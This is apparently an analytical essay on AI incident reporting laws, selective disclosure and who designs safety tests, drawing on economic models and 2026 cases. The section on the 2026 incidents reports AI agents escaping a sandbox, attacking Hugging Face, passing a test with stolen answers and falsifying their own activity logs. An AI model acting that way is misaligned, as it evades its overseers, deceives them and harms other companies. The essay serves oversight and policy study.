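| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | – |

The bottom row shows unraveling, which is fragile. If 1% of developers have no result, the 9% of the others with the worst results can hide them by appearing to have none. More testing can also increase hiding at first. When the share of developers with a result rises from 50% to 75%, the share of all developers that hide one rises from 21% to 25%, because more developers have a result to hide.

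If the model is right, an auditor could help without finding the incident itself, by certifying that a developer monitors its systems well enough to notice incidents. Outsiders would then know that the developer had evidence, and its silence would become suspicious again.

Voluntary disclosure also rewards developers for testing. When half of developers have a result, a developer without one gets 0.41. A developer with a result gets 0.59 on average, because it can publish a good result and hide a bad one. If a law made every developer publish whatever it found, and all of them obeyed, outsiders would know that a silent developer had no result and would expect 0.5. A developer that tested would also get 0.5 on average, so testing would no longer bring any reward. A disclosure law can therefore discourage testing.

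Outsiders may also hear about an incident from someone other than the developer. Guttman and Kremer (2024) add a news source of uncertain accuracy to this kind of model. The news tends to be more accurate when the manager is informed, and the manager decides what to disclose before seeing it. The model then has no equilibrium in pure strategies. An informed manager always discloses values above one threshold, never discloses values below a lower one, and randomises in between, so a modeller who includes an outside source can no longer assume a single cutoff.

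### A duty to report

A legal duty changes the developer's decision only if breaking it has consequences. *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose* (Dye, 2013) assumes that firms weigh the advantages and disadvantages of obeying a disclosure law as they would for any other decision.

In the example with half of developers informed, suppose that a developer hiding a result faces an expected penalty of 0.1. The level below which it stays silent then falls from 0.41 to 0.32. Ending concealment takes an expected penalty of 0.5, whatever share of developers is informed, because if nobody hid anything, outsiders would again expect 0.5 from a silent developer, and a developer with a result of 0 would gain 0.5, before any penalty, by hiding it. As the law reduces concealment, outsiders expect better results from silent developers, which increases this gain for the developer with the worst result.

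Data breaches have provided the best-studied case. Laube and Böhme (2015), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, model a law that requires firms to report breaches to an authority:

1. Two firms each decide how much to spend on security. A breach at one can spread to the other.
2. A firm that suffers a breach may or may not notice it. In the paper's main figures, it notices 80% of breaches.
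3. A firm that has noticed a breach decides whether to report it. Reporting costs k, mainly through paperwork and damage to its reputation.
4. The regulator audits firms that have not reported a breach with probability a. An audit always finds a breach if there was one, and the firm then bears the cost k and a sanction S.
5. The authority uses the reports to help other firms protect themselves.

An audit reveals the breach but not whether the firm knew about it. The regulator therefore punishes a firm that honestly missed a breach the same way as one that hid it.

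A firm that has noticed a breach reports it if k is no more than a(k + S), or

a ≥ k / (k + S).

The share of firms that the regulator must audit to make them report is b/(b + f), the threshold from the one-round inspection game, where b is now the reporting cost that a firm avoids by concealing an incident and f is the sanction. The tie-breaking rule is also the same, since Laube and Böhme assume that a firm reports when it is indifferent. If the sanction equals the reporting cost, the regulator has to audit half of all firms. Germany had about 80,000 firms with more than 50 employees in 2012, so a law covering them all would have required some 40,000 audits. Without audits, no sanction is large enough to make firms report, because nobody discovers the concealment.

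Laube and Böhme conclude that a law requiring firms to report breaches to an authority benefits society only if breaches spread easily, reporting is cheap, firms notice most breaches and the authority makes good use of the reports. They consider the last condition unproven. They make the law look worse by counting sanctions as a cost to society, although the government receives the money, and better by treating audits as free.

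They also warn that raising sanctions to save on audits harms firms that honestly missed a breach. Their formulas don't support this if the regulator lowers the audit rate to the new minimum. At that minimum, a(k + S) equals k, so a missed breach costs a firm k on average whatever the sanction. Fewer firms pay, but each pays more, which is worse only for firms that dislike risk.

The same equation implies that, at the lowest audit rate that makes firms report, a breach that a firm misses costs it as much, on average, as one that it notices and reports. The law therefore gives the firm no reason to look for breaches. This problem is more serious than the previous one, but it is not visible in Laube and Böhme's model because the model assumes that noticing a breach costs nothing.

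### A developer that would rather not know

In an invented example, not taken from Laube and Böhme, a developer has a 0.3 chance of an incident. Monitoring costs it 1, and reporting an incident costs it 5. An audit finds an unreported incident with probability 0.25, and the sanction is 40. A developer caught by an audit pays only the sanction, unlike in Laube and Böhme's model. The expected penalty for an unreported incident is therefore 0.25 × 40 = 10. This is more than the 5 it costs to report, so a developer that knows of an incident does better to report it.

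Suppose first that the law punishes only knowing concealment. A developer that doesn't monitor never knows of an incident, so it pays nothing. A developer with perfect monitoring pays 1 for the monitoring and another 5 if it reports an incident, which happens 30% of the time, so its expected cost is 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.5. The developer therefore prefers not to monitor, and the authority receives no reports.

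If the law instead punishes any unreported incident that an audit finds, not monitoring costs 0.3 × 10 = 3, and perfect monitoring still costs 2.5. The developer now monitors. But real monitoring misses things, and the developer pays for the incidents it misses as well as for those it reports. If monitoring catches 80% of incidents, the total is

1 + 0.3 × (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10) = 2.8.

If it catches 60%, the total is 3.1, and the developer stops looking.

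| Share of incidents that monitoring catches | Developer's cost if it monitors | Developer's cost if it doesn't | Audit chance needed to make monitoring worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5 | 3 | 20.8% |
| 80% | 2.8 | 3 | 22.9% |
| 60% | 3.1 | 3 | 26.4% |
| 40% | 3.4 | 3 | 33.3% |

When the chance of an audit is 25%, the developer monitors only if monitoring catches more than two-thirds of incidents. A 12.5% chance would be enough to make it report incidents it already knew about. A regulator that considers only whether developers report known incidents will therefore audit too rarely to make them monitor. The last column also shows that the regulator has to audit more when monitoring catches fewer incidents, as is likely for new kinds of AI incident.

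The strict rule punishes developers for incidents they tried to detect but missed. A developer whose monitoring catches 80% of incidents still expects to pay 0.6 in sanctions for the rest. A regulator could avoid this by punishing only developers that knowingly conceal incidents and separately fining those that don't monitor. If an audit always showed whether a developer had monitored, a fine above 10 would make perfect monitoring worthwhile. But the developer would do even better with monitoring that never caught anything, because that would cost it only 1. The regulator would therefore have to judge the quality of the monitoring, and a developer that chooses its own test before any results exist could simply choose a weak one.

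A developer would also monitor for its own sake, even under the lenient rule, if an unnoticed incident did it extra damage of more than 8.3. But much of the harm from an escaped AI system may fall on other companies, and the developer doesn't count that harm when deciding whether to monitor.

### Detection against prevention

In *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities*, Laube and Böhme let each firm divide its budget between preventing breaches, detecting them and ordinary business. An unnoticed breach costs the firm half its annual budget, because the attacker can move through its network, while a breach that the firm notices and reports costs it 2%. To keep the model simple, they assume that if the regulator enforces the law, it audits every firm.

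They find that firms under such a law spend more on detection and less on prevention than would maximise their joint profits. A higher sanction increases spending on detection only. It makes an unnoticed breach more expensive, so the firm detects more breaches. These two effects cancel out and leave the average cost of a breach unchanged, so the firm has no reason to prevent more breaches.

The claim that firms detect too much is less worrying than it sounds. With a sanction of 1% of the budget, the model's formulas imply that firms notice about 5% of breaches, while the supposed optimum is about 1%. Without the law, they notice about 56%. Detection falls because reporting makes even a noticed breach expensive, so firms spend on prevention instead. The chance of a breach then drops from 93% to 42%.

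These figures depend heavily on a parameter for how productive detection is, which Laube and Böhme set at 250, though they acknowledge that such values are hard to estimate. Raising it to 300 increases the share of breaches that firms notice under the law from 5% to about 48%.

The model also assumes that when the authority passes on what it learns about firms' security practices, the benefit doesn't depend on how many breaches the firms notice. This assumption probably matters more for AI, because reports of AI incidents are valuable mainly for revealing failures that nobody had foreseen. If each report taught other developers something new, the best level of detection would be higher, and firms might detect too little. Laube and Böhme's 2015 model includes this benefit but doesn't let firms choose how much to spend on detection.

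Field evidence on reporting laws is indirect. Obaydin, Xu and Zurbruegg (2024), in *The unintended cost of data breach notification laws*, study US states that adopted such laws at different times. They find that the laws increased the risk that a firm's share price would crash, and suggest that managers were holding back bad news for fear that investors would overreact to a breach. The timing of the laws makes the link to share prices fairly convincing, but a crash doesn't directly show what managers hid. Franke and Simons (2023), in *Enforcement and disclosure*, warn that enforcing disclosure rules may change what firms disclose voluntarily.

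### Who disclosed the incidents of 2026

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that agents built on its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

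OpenAI's announcement is weak evidence that developers volunteer bad news, because the victim had already made the attack public and an investigation might have traced it to OpenAI anyway. The situation resembles Guttman and Kremer's model, where an outside source may reveal what an informed party withholds. A day before the announcement, OpenAI had disclosed another case, in which a model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Outsiders could see that post too.

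In another incident, autonomous agents hijacked a German website in May. OpenAI's connection became public only in September, when Reuters reported it, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The delay could mean that OpenAI hid the incident, failed to notice it or didn't realise that its agents were responsible. As in Dye's model, outsiders can't tell which.

Even an investigation may not show whether a developer concealed something or didn't know about it. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI's permission. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although it acknowledged having detected irregular activity in May. Laube and Böhme assumed that an audit can't separate concealment from ignorance. This investigation couldn't do so partly because the investigators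 had agreed not to examine whether OpenAI had responded properly to what it knew.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This fits Dye's model, in which developers disclose more when outsiders become more confident that the developers have evidence. After July, outsiders had good reason to expect every large developer to search its records. The disclosures also fit simpler explanations. For example, admitting to a problem may harm a developer less when a rival has just admitted to the same one.

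In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) analyse 18 such incidents and caution that disclosure determines which cases enter the record. A developer that monitors carefully and publishes what it finds may look worse than one that does neither, so the number of disclosed incidents is not a sound basis for ranking developers.

### Whether the law required a report

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", which all three define in the same way. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers, under certain conditions, a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena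 consider whether the July attack met each part of this definition.

| Part of the definition | Reason to think that the attack met it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert its controls or monitoring | The agents bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers | They may simply have used every available means of solving the task |
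| This happened outside an evaluation designed to produce such behaviour | The test measured hacking in a closed environment, not attacks on real companies | The attack began during a test of hacking ability |
| It showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe | The agents carried out a real attack without human direction | The attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage |

They consider the last part the hardest to satisfy and doubt that the law covered the attack. A deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a state hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Later that month, METR reported that agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs, which strengthened the case for deception but did not resolve the question of catastrophic risk.

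KQED describes the law as excluding the kind of test that OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading is more precise, because the wording they quote excludes only a test designed to produce the deceptive behaviour. Without that limit, a developer could avoid reporting by calling any risky activity a test.

The definition also requires a developer to know a lot before it has to report, because someone has to investigate to decide whether a model was deceptive or whether an event showed a greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are supposed to produce this information. In the monitoring illustration, a developer avoided all costs under the lenient rule by never learning of an incident. Under this definition, a developer may be able to do the same by noticing an incident but not investigating it.

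The deadline has a similar effect. KQED reports that a California developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, so a developer that discovers nothing never misses the deadline. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill described the period as 15 days from the incident. A missed deadline could penalise a developer for failing to look for incidents only if the period runs from the incident.

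California also requires large developers to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Arnold and Llerena point out that a company has a reason to skip risk assessments or do them badly if it has to report only those assessments and no law sets minimum requirements for them. According to the Assembly's analysis, the bill set no particular standards and required developers only to explain whether and how they assess such risks.

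### Penalties, audits and the cost of honesty

The incentives to report are weak even for an incident that clearly meets the definition. The law firm O'Melveny puts the maximum civil penalty in California at $1 million per violation. Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a developer $10 million in lost business and delays. Under Laube and Böhme's formula, the developer would report only if the chance of being found out were at least 10/11, or about 91%.

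Reporting could cost much more if the news became public. Laube and Böhme cite a study in which announcing a security breach reduced a firm's market value by 2.1% on average within two days. For a company worth $100 billion, that would be $2.1 billion, and a penalty of $1 million would make almost no difference. A report that the state kept secret would cost much less. If it cost $100,000, a 9% chance of being found out would be enough to make the developer report.

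Reports under California's SB 53 go to the state and not to the public, as KQED notes, which makes reporting less damaging to the developer. The law does less to raise the chance that a hidden incident is discovered. SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required annual third-party audits, but SB 53 does not require them. A developer that hides an incident therefore risks exposure mainly by victims, journalists and employees, whom SB 53 protects if they blow the whistle. Victims are unlikely to expose an incident that stays inside the company or causes harm slowly.

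At the August hearing, seven months after SB 53 took effect, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. Without audits, a regulator that receives no reports can't tell whether developers had no qualifying incidents, missed them or hid them.

Arnold and Llerena recommend a wider definition, powers of investigation, confidentiality and regular reports that aggregate or anonymise incidents. In Laube and Böhme's terms, investigations raise *a*, while confidentiality and anonymity lower *k*. Regular reports could also help because a developer that hides a known incident would have to lie, for example by writing "we found no incidents", and a lie is easier to prove than a failure to speak.

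Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to strengthen SB 53 about a month after the attack. The request may reflect a change of mind, but it also fits the company's interests. Arnold and Llerena note that under voluntary reporting, companies that share information face more scrutiny than those that don't. A developer that has already disclosed its failures therefore has a reason to want a law that makes its rivals disclose theirs.

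### What companies tell their investors

Companies listed in the United States must already use their filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to tell investors about material risks, meaning risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these filings cover the harms that AI systems actually cause.

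The researchers collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to early September 2026, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. Two language models sorted the incidents and the risks named in the filings into the same 24 types, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities. The main model's labels agreed closely with a person's in the samples that both coded. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare a filing in force before the incident with the next one after it.

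| When filings named the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

These figures measure only whether a company had warned about a kind of risk. Companies themselves reported just 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%). When a filing had already warned about the risk, the next one usually repeated the warning unchanged or revised it only in general terms. Meta, for example, added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that the risk had already materialised.

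Whether filings had named the relevant type of risk before an incident depended strongly on who was harmed. They had done so for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. Differences in how much companies disclose explain only part of this gap. At Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, filings had named the risk before 60–66% of system failures and 0–4% of harms to society. The gap was also much smaller when the researchers randomly reassigned the risk types among each company's incidents in the same year.

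The pattern fits the unraveling argument, which works only if the audience cares about what the developer is hiding. Investors care about harms that reduce profits, so they have little reason to punish silence about a harm that falls on the public and costs the company nothing. Allmendinger and colleagues observed filings but not costs, so they can't rule out that some companies left out harms that mattered to investors.

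Disclosure has improved. In 2022, filings never named the type of risk involved in 68% of incidents, and by the first half of 2026 that share had fallen to 26%. Some of this improvement may be general warnings that tell investors little. Earlier research cited by Allmendinger and colleagues found that after the SEC issued cybersecurity guidance in 2011, firms began to warn about breaches whether or not they were especially exposed, and the warnings became less closely related to later breaches. In the unraveling argument, a disclosure reveals the developer's true level of safety, but a warning that every company gives reveals almost nothing, and a company can give it without admitting to any incident.

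The matching is also lenient, because a single vague sentence can count as a warning. Stricter matching would increase the share of incidents with no matching warning in the filings. Counting a warning about any AI harm would reduce that share, but only to 26%.

The study has two larger limitations for predicting what frontier developers will do. First, it covers only companies that file with the SEC, which leaves out private ones such as OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had more incidents in the databases than any company in the study except Alphabet. Second, every incident in the databases had already become public, usually through the press. The study therefore shows that companies say little about incidents outsiders already know about, not how many incidents they have kept secret.

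## Who designs the test and decides what is published

A developer that chooses its own test can publish every result truthfully and still win approval for many unsafe systems, because it can pick a test that unsafe systems sometimes pass.

Economists call such a choice information design, or Bayesian persuasion. The designer takes the game as given and chooses what the players will know. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) contrasts this with designing the rules of the game for players whose information is already fixed.

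*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduced the standard model with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Both initially believe there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if the evidence raises this to at least 50%. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of the time. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of the time, although she knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

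### A release decision

Suppose a developer needs a regulator's approval to release an AI system. Both believe that the system is safe with a probability of 60%, and neither knows more than that. The developer gets 1 if the regulator approves the system and 0 if it doesn't. The regulator gets 1 for approving a safe system, −4 for approving an unsafe one and 0 for rejecting either, so it approves when the chance that the system is safe is at least 80%. The game has four steps:

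1. The developer chooses a test, and the regulator sees how the test works.
2. The developer runs the test.
3. The developer reports the result truthfully.
4. The regulator approves or rejects the system.

Suppose the test passes every safe system and a share x of the unsafe ones. After a pass, the chance that the system is safe is

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4x),

which equals 80% when x is 37.5%.

| Test | Approvals | Unsafe releases | Regulator's average payoff |
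|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Reveals the truth | 60% | 0% | 0.6 |
| Passes all safe systems and 37.5% of unsafe ones | 75% | 15% | 0 |
| Passes all safe systems and 50% of unsafe ones | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The test in the third row is the best one for the developer. At least 80% of the systems the regulator approves must be safe, and only 60% of all systems are safe, so the regulator can approve at most 0.6/0.8 = 75% of all systems. This test gives the regulator information, but the regulator's average payoff is the same as with no test, so the developer gets the whole benefit of testing.

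The developer needs two commitments to achieve this. It must be unable to swap the original test for an easier one after the regulator has examined the original, and it must be unable to change the test's result. Otherwise it would report a pass every time, and the regulator would ignore the report.

### The regulator's indifference

When a system passes the developer's best test, the regulator is indifferent between approving and rejecting it, because if the regulator strictly preferred to approve, the developer could let a few more unsafe systems pass without losing any approvals. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove a general version of this result.

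The model therefore needs a tie-breaking rule, as the announced inspection rate did. If the regulator rejects when indifferent, no best test exists, because a test that passes 37.4% of unsafe systems gets 74.96% of all systems approved, one that passes 37.49% gets 74.996% approved, and so on. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the receiver breaks ties in the sender's favour, which guarantees that a best test exists. Mensch (2026), in *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion*, describes this assumption as standard and points out that it is needed in more than rare special cases.

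The developer has to leave a margin if it doesn't know exactly how cautious the regulator is. Suppose the regulator's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 75% and 85%, and only the regulator knows it. The developer then does best with a test that meets the 85% threshold. This test passes 26.5% of unsafe systems, which lowers approvals to 71% and unsafe releases to 11%. A regulator whose threshold is 80% gets an average payoff of about 0.18 instead of 0. A regulator that lets developers design their own tests may therefore have a reason not to publish its exact threshold.

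Liability can also change which test the developer chooses. If each unsafe release costs the developer more than the 1 it gains from approval, its best test is one that fully reveals whether the system is safe. But a liability of 0.9 has no effect on the test, because the developer still gains 0.1 from each unsafe system that is approved.

### Changing one choice at a time

The table keeps the original numbers and changes who designs the test, what the developer knows or what it can do with the result.

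| Arrangement | Approvals | Unsafe releases |
|---|---|---|
| Developer designs one public test and must report the result | 75% | 15% |
| Regulator designs the test | 60% | 0% |
| Developer can invent results | 0% | 0% |
| Developer can hide the result of a test that the regulator knows about | 75% | 15% |
| Developer tests in private and publishes one result | Up to 75% | Up to 15% |
| Developer runs two tests and publishes one, but the regulator thinks there was only one | 84% | 24% |
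| Developer already knows whether the system is safe and can prove it | 60% | 0% |
| Developer already knows the system's exact safety score and can prove as much about it as it likes | Up to 75% | Up to 15% |

If the regulator designs the test, it chooses the most informative one available, which may still be imperfect. If that test passes 10% of unsafe systems, the regulator approves 64% of systems, and 4% of all systems are unsafe but released. A developer that designs its own test can still make this test less informative, until it passes 37.5% of unsafe systems. Advances in testing therefore help the regulator only if it has some control over which test the developer uses.

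The regulator could get the same result without designing the test, by committing to approve only systems that are certain to be safe. The developer's best response would be a test that reveals whether the system is safe. But the commitment would require the regulator to reject a system that was 90% likely to be safe, even though approving it would be worth 0.5 on average. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022) describes earlier models in which the receiver gains nothing from committing in advance. In those models the sender already has its evidence, whereas here the commitment helps the regulator because it changes which test the developer designs.

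An inspector can use information design too. Kamenica describes a 2006 model by the economist Edward Lazear in which the police have too few officers to deter speeding on every road and do best by making their patrols partly predictable. The inspector in the one-round inspection game was also understaffed, able to inspect only 15% of releases when deterrence required 20%. If it announced that all its inspections would fall within a particular three-quarters of releases, the inspection rate among those releases would be 20%. With ties broken in the inspector's favour, violations would fall from 100% to 25%.

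### If the developer can invent or hide results

Verifying test results is of little use to the regulator if the developer still chooses the test. A developer that can invent results gets no approvals, because the regulator can't tell from a reported pass whether the system is safe. An auditor that guaranteed honest reporting and nothing else would raise the developer's average payoff from 0 to 0.75 but leave the regulator's at 0.

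The guarantee doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the developer has a 10% chance of being able to replace a fail with a pass unnoticed. If it designs a test that passes 30.6% of unsafe systems, then 37.5% of unsafe systems are reported as passing, and the regulator still approves 75% of all systems. If the chance of replacing a fail unnoticed exceeds 37.5%, the regulator approves no systems, even if the test is perfect.

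Hiding a result is much less damaging than inventing one. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that if the receiver knows which test the sender ran, and the sender can withhold the result but not falsify it, the possible outcomes are the same as when the sender must report everything. In the release example, a developer gains nothing by withholding a fail, because the regulator knows about the test and treats silence as a fail.

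Kamenica and Gentzkow give medical research as an example of commitment. Major journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers entered it in a public registry before recruiting patients. A similar registry for AI safety tests would prevent a developer from quietly dropping a test that went badly.

### If the developer publishes one test out of several

Without such a registry, the developer can keep testing a system in private until it passes. An unsafe system has a 61% chance of passing at least one of two independent runs of the original test. If the regulator believes that the published pass was the only result, it approves 84% of systems, and 24% of all systems are unsafe but released. The regulator's average payoff is then about −0.4, which is worse than with no test.

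In Arieli and Stewart's *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2026), the sender chooses its tests, runs them in private and publishes any selection of the results. The receiver understands this but doesn't know how many tests the sender was able to run. Arieli and Stewart prove that the sender can still do as well as if it had committed to a single public test and to reporting the result.

For this to work in the release example, each test has to be stricter. If every developer can run n tests and publishes any pass it gets, an unsafe system that passes each test with probability x gets a published pass with probability 1 − (1 − x)ⁿ, which has to equal 37.5%.

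| Tests that the developer can run | Share of unsafe systems that each test may pass | Chance that the system is safe, if the pass were the only result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 80% |
| 2 | 20.9% | 88% |
| 5 | 9.0% | 94% |
| 10 | 4.6% | 97% |

The regulator discounts each published pass back to 80%. To do this, it needs to know how common different numbers of tests are, but not how many a particular developer ran. If half of developers can run one test, a quarter two, an eighth three and so on, each test may pass 23% of unsafe systems.

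The result has two main conditions. First, the sender must always be able to run at least one test. Second, the receiver must have a punishing action, meaning one that the sender never prefers to any action it would get under the best committed test. In the release example, rejection is a punishing action that the regulator can use against a developer that publishes an unexpected test. The second condition always holds if the sender's payoff depends only on what the receiver does. The model also assumes that the sender can't fake results, doesn't know the answer when it chooses its tests, and can design them however it likes.

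If 1% of developers could not run a test, the approval rate would fall slightly, from 75% to 74.25%, because those developers would have nothing to publish and the regulator would reject their systems.

Breaking the second condition can matter more. In one of Arieli and Stewart's examples, the sender wants the receiver to adopt a bad product but not a good one. A sender with a spare test uses it to learn privately whether the product is good and stays silent if it is, so the outcome under commitment is no longer an equilibrium.

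Even when both conditions hold, the players may not reach the sender's best outcome, because the release game has another equilibrium. In this equilibrium, the regulator approves a system only if the published test proves it is safe. It assumes that the developer picked any other pass from several results. The developer therefore runs a test that reveals whether the system is safe, and the regulator approves 60% of systems. Which equilibrium occurs depends on what evidence developers expect the regulator to accept. A regulator could influence those expectations by publishing a standard before developers choose their tests.

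### If the developer already knows the answer

A developer that knows whether its system is safe, and can prove it, has no use for the 37.5% test. The regulator then infers from silence that a system is unsafe, as in the unraveling argument, and approves 60% of systems.

This changes if safety comes in degrees. Suppose each system has a safety score, the top 60% of systems are safe, and the developer knows its system's score. If the system is in the top 75%, the developer proves that and nothing more. Of the systems in that group, 80% are safe, so a regulator that learns nothing else approves. The developer recovers the 75% approval rate without committing to anything, because it can prove a vague claim instead of revealing its exact score.

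*Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) gives general conditions for this. With a rich enough range of possible states, at least one best policy under commitment involves no randomness, like the cut-off at 75%. Such a policy is also an equilibrium without commitment if the sender does at least as well in every state as it would if the receiver knew the truth. This always holds when the receiver has only two actions, such as approving and rejecting. The regulator can again do better if developers expect it to reject vague claims. Developers with safe systems would then prove that they were in the top 60%, and the others would have nothing useful to prove.

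The sender does worse in some other models. In *Communicating with Anecdotes*, the sender wants both to inform and to persuade the receiver. If the sender cannot commit to a communication strategy in advance, even a small desire to persuade can greatly reduce how much it communicates.

There is little field evidence on how well any of these models predict behaviour. Mensch notes that the few studies outside the laboratory assume a particular form for the designer's problem. He proposes a test of whether someone's decisions could result from optimal persuasion by an unknown sender. To use it on AI approvals, an analyst would have to know which systems were safe, and that may not become clear until long after their release.

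### What embedded assessors may publish

Who controls a test and its results is now a practical question for AI developers. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get much the same access as an employee to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, report that METR carried out the first in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The second was the investigation at OpenAI of the Hugging Face attack. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting such assessments.

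Charnock and colleagues compare four levels of publication:

| What the public learns | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Lowest risk of exposing secrets or weaknesses | No public accountability |
| That a review took place, with its purpose and dates | Some transparency at little risk | May create a false sense of security |
| A summary of the findings | Less work to prepare and check than a detailed report | Readers can't examine the evidence |
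| A detailed report | Readers can judge the evidence and the developer's response | More work, and a greater risk of exposing sensitive details |

They also discuss an exit clause that lets the developer block publication of the findings but still makes the purpose and dates of the review public. The clause makes developers more willing to take part, but it also lets them suppress bad news.

In the release model, making the dates public seems to matter a great deal. Suppose half of all developers host a review that reveals whether their system is safe, and they block every unfavourable report and publish every favourable one. As before, 60% of systems are safe. If the public doesn't know which developers hosted a review, any system without a report has a 43% chance of being safe. A customer who requires only a 40% chance will buy such a system, even if its developer blocked a damning report.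 If the public knows who hosted a review, a missing report from one of those developers means that the system is unsafe, while a system nobody has reviewed still has a 60% chance of being safe.

Real developers may also block reports for innocent reasons. If they blocked a fifth of the favourable ones to protect trade secrets, a system with a blocked report would have a 23% chance of being safe. That would still put off the customer, but developers could then plausibly cite trade secrets for any blocked report, and some readers will misjudge how much weight to give that excuse.

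Redactions that readers don't know about are harder to interpret than a blocked report. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood Research let OpenAI redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work, though the published report discussed how much the redactions mattered. A broader METR report, which included findings from the Anthropic assessment, left out some context without marking each omission. A reader of that report is like a regulator that sees one test and doesn't know how many others were run.

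Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter. Evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether any redactions affected their conclusions, and developers could redact only narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information. These rules would largely prevent selective publication within an assessment. Developers could still choose when to invite evaluators, and Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may be more eager to arrange one-off reviews when they expect good results.

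Full publication also does not fix a badly chosen test. If the developer in the release example published every detail of its 37.5% test, unsafe releases would still be at 15%. Access terms may therefore matter more than publication terms. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators get any additional information they ask for unless the developer gives a specific reason to refuse. This would give evaluators much of the control over what they test.

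### When better information hurts the person who gets it

Someone who makes a decision alone can't be worse off for receiving free information, because they can ignore it. But they can be worse off if other people know about the information and respond to it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) shows that an AI system can harm the person it is meant to help.

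In the example, the world is in one of two equally likely states. A defender guesses the state or declines to guess, and at the same time an attacker chooses between two actions, L and R. Each cell lists the defender's payoff first.

| | Attacker chooses L | Attacker chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| Defender guesses correctly | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Defender declines to guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Defender guesses wrongly | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

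Without help, the defender has a 50% chance of losing 10 if it guesses, so it declines no matter what the attacker does. The attacker's best response is R, and the defender gets 3.

Now suppose an AI system knows the state and can tell the defender privately. Whichever action the attacker takes, the defender does better by guessing correctly than by declining (2 instead of 1, or 4 instead of 3), so the AI always reveals the state and the defender always guesses. The attacker can't see the message but knows about the AI and expects a correct guess, so it switches to L, and the defender's payoff falls from 3 to 2.

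The information itself helps the defender. If the attacker didn't know about the AI, it would still choose R, and the defender would get 4. The defender is worse off because the attacker expects the defender to be informed. If the AI could credibly commit to silence, the defender would get 3 again, but once the AI has seen the state, it always has a reason to reveal it.

Public information can do more damage. In another example from Mattsson and colleagues, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. The attacker can't tell which, so it makes a minor attack, and the defender gets 2 whether strong or weak. If an AI can publicly prove that a strong defender is strong, it does so, and the attacker leaves that defender alone. The attacker then infers that any defender without such proof is weak and launches a major attack. A strong defender now gets 3 and a weak one −10, so the average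 falls from 2 to −3.5. Detailed reports on developers' security could have a similar effect, because attackers could infer that companies with no good results to publish have weak security.

These examples prove that information can hurt in some games, but their payoffs are invented to produce that result, so they don't show that secrecy is generally better. They also include only the defender's losses. If a developer keeps a weakness secret and customers or the public bear most of the harm from it, the developer may gain at their expense.

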